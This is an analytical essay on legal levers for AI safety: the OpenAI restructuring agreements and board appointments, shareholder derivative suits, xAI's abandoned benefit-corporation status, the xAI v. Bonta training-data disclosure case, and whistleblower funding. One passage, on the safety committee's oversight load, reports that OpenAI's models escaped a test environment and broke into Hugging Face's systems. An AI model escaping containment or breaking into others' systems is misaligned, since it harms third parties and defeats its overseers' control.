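Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). "Hastily" is unfair, since Jennings had spent a year on her review and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. But Toberoff was right that the officials' consent did not make the restructuring lawful. The memorandum states that it does not decide anyone's rights in other litigation, and in *Holt* the court let trustees challenge a change that California's attorney general had accepted. Musk's suit did not settle whether the restructuring was lawful, because he lost on the ground that he had sued too late.

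### Whether outside pressure helped

Whitmer believes the coalition's advocacy influenced the agreements in two ways. Public support gave the attorneys general the confidence to resist a rich opponent, and the advocates explained to the attorneys general's staff why ordinary questions of corporate governance mattered so much at a company trying to build AGI. As a small sign of this influence, he noted that one of the agreements used the word "primacy", an unusual term in this setting that the coalition had used in its advocacy.

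The word does not appear in California's memorandum. It appears three times in Jennings's press release, but the release also weakens the inference. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she had been concerned with the primacy of the safety mission since her review began on 9 October 2024, six months before the coalition's first letter. The office wrote that account a year later and may have borrowed the coalition's language to describe an older concern. Either way, Jennings was involved before the letter. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported on 2 January that she had told the judge in Musk's case about her review.

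The similarity between the coalition's requests and the result is better evidence of its influence. Whitmer asked in May for the PBC's certificate to give the mission priority, and in October it did, at least for safety and security. But the attorneys general had their own lawyers, who could have reached the same idea, and other groups were also petitioning them. Other events pushed in the same direction. In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, both attorneys general warned OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, as MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) reported. Whitmer credited Jennings with acting early and doubted that anyone would ever know how much the outside pressure mattered. The coalition probably helped, but nothing public shows that the attorneys general would have accepted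 a weaker deal without it.

### Whitmer's signs of success, a year later

In November 2025 Whitmer and his co-authors listed developments that would show whether OpenAI was taking the new structure seriously. One was the appointment of a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. The agreements required this appointment within a year. Whitmer hoped the new director would be an expert in AI safety but feared it would be a "shill".

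The first appointments were discouraging. In July 2026, as OpenAI considered a stock market listing in 2027, it added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both joined the nonprofit's and the PBC's boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers. On 9 September, however, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback. He also joined the SSC. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, quoted his warning that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

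*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, argues that OpenAI did the bare minimum, since all but two of the nonprofit's 11 directors also serve on the PBC's board, and suggests a public relations motive. Both criticisms may be fair, but Christiano clearly passes Whitmer's test of expertise and independence.

Whitmer had hoped the SSC would have staff, but when the Not For Private Gain coalition reviewed OpenAI's progress in September 2026, it found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time for the committee. The nonprofit still had no chief executive, although it had hired people to give away money. It could easily afford more staff. By December it had $167 billion and was the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant"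 with its promise to supply the nonprofit with staff and resources. But the nonprofit's directors may never have asked for them, and the PBC has to provide only what the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides.

The shortage matters because the SSC had a great deal to oversee. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The coalition argued that this cast doubt on whether the company was putting the mission first on safety. The incident shows poor supervision, but it is weak evidence that anyone put profit first, because people who care only about safety can also make bad mistakes. The public does not know what the SSC knew beforehand. The SSC's power to halt a release would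 not have helped by itself, because the models escaped during testing. Part-time directors can order better precautions only if someone tells them about the problem.

In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not yet published its first mission report. The coalition asked that the report explain how the SSC had used its powers and whether the nonprofit would keep control after a stock market listing.

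The coalition had also asked for the terms of the warrant, but its September review mentions no disclosure of them. Without knowing the number of shares, outsiders cannot tell whether the warrant makes up for the nonprofit giving up profits above the old cap. The warrant also gives the nonprofit a financial reason to favour fast growth, which could influence the SSC when it decides whether to delay a model. A stock market listing would probably lead OpenAI to disclose the terms, since a company selling shares to the public has to describe such rights.

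The September review records no lawsuit or other enforcement action by Bonta or Jennings under the agreements. They may have pressed OpenAI in their regular meetings, but those meetings are private, so the public cannot tell whether the officials were satisfied, were negotiating, or had stopped paying close attention.

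## Shareholders, disclosure laws and whistleblowers as other routes

Charity law applies to OpenAI's business only because a nonprofit controls it. Most of OpenAI's rivals have no nonprofit parent, so no attorney general can hold them to a charitable purpose. Whitmer and LASST have therefore looked for other legal claims and for people with the right to bring them.

### Suing as a shareholder

OpenAI's restructuring gave the new PBC shareholders, who can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors.

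Delaware lets shareholders sue a PBC in this way only if they together hold at least 2% of its shares, as Whitmer explained to 80,000 Hours in November 2025. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

At the time of the interview, the nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, so the whole company was worth about $500 billion and 2% of it about $10 billion. By December 2026 the nonprofit had $167 billion. If nearly all of that was its stake in the company, and the stake was still 26%, the company was worth about $640 billion and 2% of it about $13 billion. If new investors had diluted the stake, both figures would be higher.

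Very few shareholders could meet that threshold, and those that do have little reason to sue. Microsoft, which received a 27% stake according to Bloomberg Law, profits from selling OpenAI's technology. The nonprofit could sue too, but nearly all of its directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would be authorising a lawsuit against themselves. Employees worried about safety would have to pool billions of dollars' worth of shares to sue.

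A stock market listing, which OpenAI was considering for 2027, would let many more people sue over the mission. At a value of $500 billion, $2 million would buy 0.0004% of the company, and a few wealthy supporters of an advocacy group could afford that. But a listing would probably also put OpenAI under more pressure to make a profit.

Whitmer thought OpenAI's charter made such a suit more likely to succeed. When shareholders accuse the directors of an ordinary PBC of neglecting its mission, the directors can reply that they weighed the mission against profit, as the law requires. OpenAI's directors cannot use that defense on safety and security issues, because the charter lets them consider only the mission when deciding those issues.

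But the shareholders would have little precedent to rely on, because when Whitmer spoke, no reported case had enforced a PBC's mission. Wiblin also doubted that a judge could decide what counts as reasonable AI safety, since judges have no special expertise and would hear conflicting evidence. He suggested that the case would be easier to judge after something had gone badly wrong. Whitmer mostly agreed, but pointed out that courts settle disputes about complicated technology all the time and that Delaware's Court of Chancery is very experienced in corporate governance.

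That experience would help with some cases more than others. A judge can read a board's minutes and see whether the directors discussed revenue when they overrode a safety warning. Deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release is much harder, because specialists disagree. If shareholders can win only after a disaster, their suit comes too late to prevent it, although the threat of a suit may make directors more careful.

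Whitmer saw derivative suits mainly as a way to challenge the PBC's future actions. He said it was "a big question" whether shareholders could use one to challenge the restructuring itself.

### How xAI stopped being a PBC

Shareholders can enforce a public mission only while the company still has one. LASST discovered that Musk's xAI had given its mission up.

*Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's online business register SilverFlume, records that xAI was formed on 9 March 2023. The company chose to be a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, with a duty to have a positive effect on society and the environment. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report.

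xAI ended this status in May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarises a CNBC investigation of the state's records, adds that xAI had not delivered the annual reports. In May 2025 Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff still described xAI as "a public benefit corporation", and CNBC thought he seemed unaware of the change. Fortune (2025) also listed xAI as a PBC that month. MediaPost's article includes no reply from xAI.

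LASST says that it found the change by searching xAI's corporate filings, and that xAI had told at least one court and the public that it was still a PBC. The discovery was awkward for Musk because xAI had joined his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public mission.

LASST concluded that organising an AI company as a PBC, as OpenAI has done, "is not a robust way to ensure safe AI systems". A PBC's public purpose lasts only as long as the people who control the company want to keep it. xAI dropped its purpose, and the public didn't notice for about a year. A charity, by contrast, cannot simply vote to turn its property over to private use.

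OpenAI would find it harder to do the same, because Bonta would have advance notice and could go to court. That protection comes from the nonprofit and the AG agreements, not from PBC status, so it does not undermine LASST's point.

It is less clear that losing its benefit corporation status changed how xAI behaved. MediaPost notes that a month later the company began powering its Memphis data centre with dozens of gas turbines, and the civil rights group NAACP later sued it over them. But xAI had neglected its reporting duties even as a benefit corporation, and it might well have installed the turbines anyway.

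### xAI v. Bonta

States can also regulate AI companies directly, whatever their corporate form. xAI is trying to stop California from doing so in *xAI v. Bonta*. LASST, which had lobbied California's attorney general over OpenAI, has sided with him in the case.

The case concerns Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train it. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) counts 12 topics that a summary must cover, including where the data came from, roughly how much the company used, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. It sets no penalty, but the state could probably enforce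 it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. It then asked for a preliminary injunction on three grounds, which Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* sets out. xAI argued that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation, that the law was too vague about how much detail companies must give, and that it forced xAI to speak in violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

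Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, he accepted that xAI had standing because Bonta had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But xAI had not identified any unique dataset or process that a summary would reveal. Bernal also thought the free-speech claim would probably fail.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where much depends on how strictly the judges examine the law. The participants favour different tests:

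| Test | What California would have to show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law closely fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going much further than necessary | Judge Bernal applied it |
| The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 Supreme Court case | A factual, uncontroversial disclosure, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | LASST's coalition |

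LASST and 28 scholars and civil society groups filed an amicus brief opposing Musk's company on 22 July. Whitmer said in LASST's press release that the First Amendment "should not be distorted to shield AI companies" from the kind of disclosure rules that apply to every other industry. The coalition included Encode, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig, who had all supported efforts to stop OpenAI's restructuring while Musk was suing over it.

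The coalition compares a training-data summary to the ingredients list on a food packet. It argues in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) that such a summary is commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than political opinion. xAI replies that commercial speech must propose a sale, and that it has no commercial reason to publish a summary. The coalition answers that drug makers have no commercial reason to list dangerous side effects either, and that governments require disclosures because companies would prefer to stay silent. It also points out that xAI's own lawyer compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing.

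xAI's best precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which Musk's social media company challenged another California disclosure law. That law required platforms to report how they moderated particular kinds of controversial content, and the Ninth Circuit held that this forced them to reveal opinions on political questions. The coalition says AB 2013 asks only for facts. xAI objects that one of the law's aims is to expose "biased" models, which would draw it into a political argument. The coalition responds that bias is often a technical fault. For example, a program that predicts traffic will do badly at weekends if its developers trained it only on weekday journeys.

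The coalition's answer on bias is convincing for the summaries themselves, because companies write their own and can add any explanation they like. Its answer on trade secrets is weaker. The coalition relies heavily on *Stolfi*, a 2025 case in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a state to make drug companies report information that an agency then published. That agency had to withhold confidential trade secrets, whereas AB 2013 has no exception for them, though it does have exceptions for certain security, aircraft and defence systems. xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could show competitors which data to collect. When the coalition filed its brief, the Supreme Court was also considering a request to suspend the *Stolfi* ruling, so the coalition cited two older Ninth Circuit decisions that support the same test.

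The summaries that companies have published are very general. OpenAI's lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data (data that a company generates instead of collecting). xAI's is also general, and publishing it has not visibly harmed the company. If such summaries satisfy the law, xAI's prediction of economic devastation is hard to believe. But they also give little help to the people the coalition wants to help, such as a parent who wants to know whether a chatbot's training data included images of child abuse.

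LASST's main concern is how the ruling will affect other laws. The coalition told the court that the ruling's reasoning, "not merely its result", would shape AI regulation. LASST's press release names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws that the ruling could affect. These laws deal more directly with catastrophic risk than AB 2013 does, because they require leading AI companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear xAI could damage such laws even if it loses. The judges might uphold AB 2013 only because it requires plain facts about a product. An AI company could then object that having to publish a safety framework forces it to give its opinion on which risks are serious.

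The danger to state laws is real. A federal appeals court temporarily blocked Minnesota's ban on AI-generated fake nude images after xAI challenged it, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also backed California against xAI. It argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that accurate information about commercial products helps people make informed decisions, so courts should be more lenient towards laws that require its disclosure.

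The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question was fair, because the law lists 12 broad topics without saying how much detail is enough. A ruling from the same court nine days earlier may indicate where the limit lies. The court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A summary of a company's own training data seems closer to the rules the court allowed. A safety framework, which involves predicting risks, may be closer to those it blocked.

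The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November, and companies must still comply with AB 2013. Even a decision for xAI would only block enforcement of the law against the company while the case continues. Bernal has paused the proceedings in his own court until the appeal is over.

### Whistleblowers

Shareholders and attorneys general can sue over a safety problem only if they learn about it. Disclosure laws help a little, but employees often know things that no public summary will contain. LASST runs a legal defence fund for people who reveal safety problems at AI companies.

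According to AIWI's *LASST*, a guide for whistleblowers, current and former employees, contractors and other insiders can apply to the fund without showing financial need if their legal problem is in the United States. The fund may also help journalists and relatives who support a whistleblower, but it considers their finances. Its lawyers give free, confidential advice before, during or after a disclosure, and its grants can pay for other lawyers, court fees and technical experts. They can also cover the cost of responding to a subpoena, which is useful because OpenAI has subpoenaed its critics.

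The fund does not pay living expenses, although losing a salary may deter an employee more than legal fees do. It also prefers to reimburse costs rather than pay them in advance, so some applicants may have to find the money first. It supports only lawful disclosures made in good faith and excludes anyone who obtained information by hacking.

In a lawsuit filed in California in June 2026, a former xAI engineer says the company fired him after he repeatedly warned about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The fund covers this kind of dispute, though there is no sign that LASST is involved. Such a case is mainly about how an employer treated one person, but it can also make safety warnings public, and the engineer doesn't need shares in the company or an attorney general's permission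 to sue.

### Useful precedents

LASST also follows other people's AI lawsuits, looking for rulings it can use and for cases where an amicus brief might help.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that employers' screening software had discriminated against him. In 2024 the federal judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday, which supplied the software, had acted as the employers' agent. She wrote that nothing in federal discrimination law "distinguishes between delegating functions to an automated agent versus a live human one". The ruling was preliminary, and the applicant still had to prove discrimination. LASST describes it as a ruling on the liability of deployers, the businesses that use AI, although the defendant was the supplier. The ruling is useful to LASST because it makes it harder for a company to escape responsibility by saying that a machine made the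 decision.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued a chatbot's maker after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with the chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but in 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this argument at an early stage of the case. If courts treated all chatbot output as protected speech, people harmed by chatbots would find it much harder to sue. Like *xAI v. Bonta*, the case tests how far AI companies can use the First Amendment to avoid legal responsibility.
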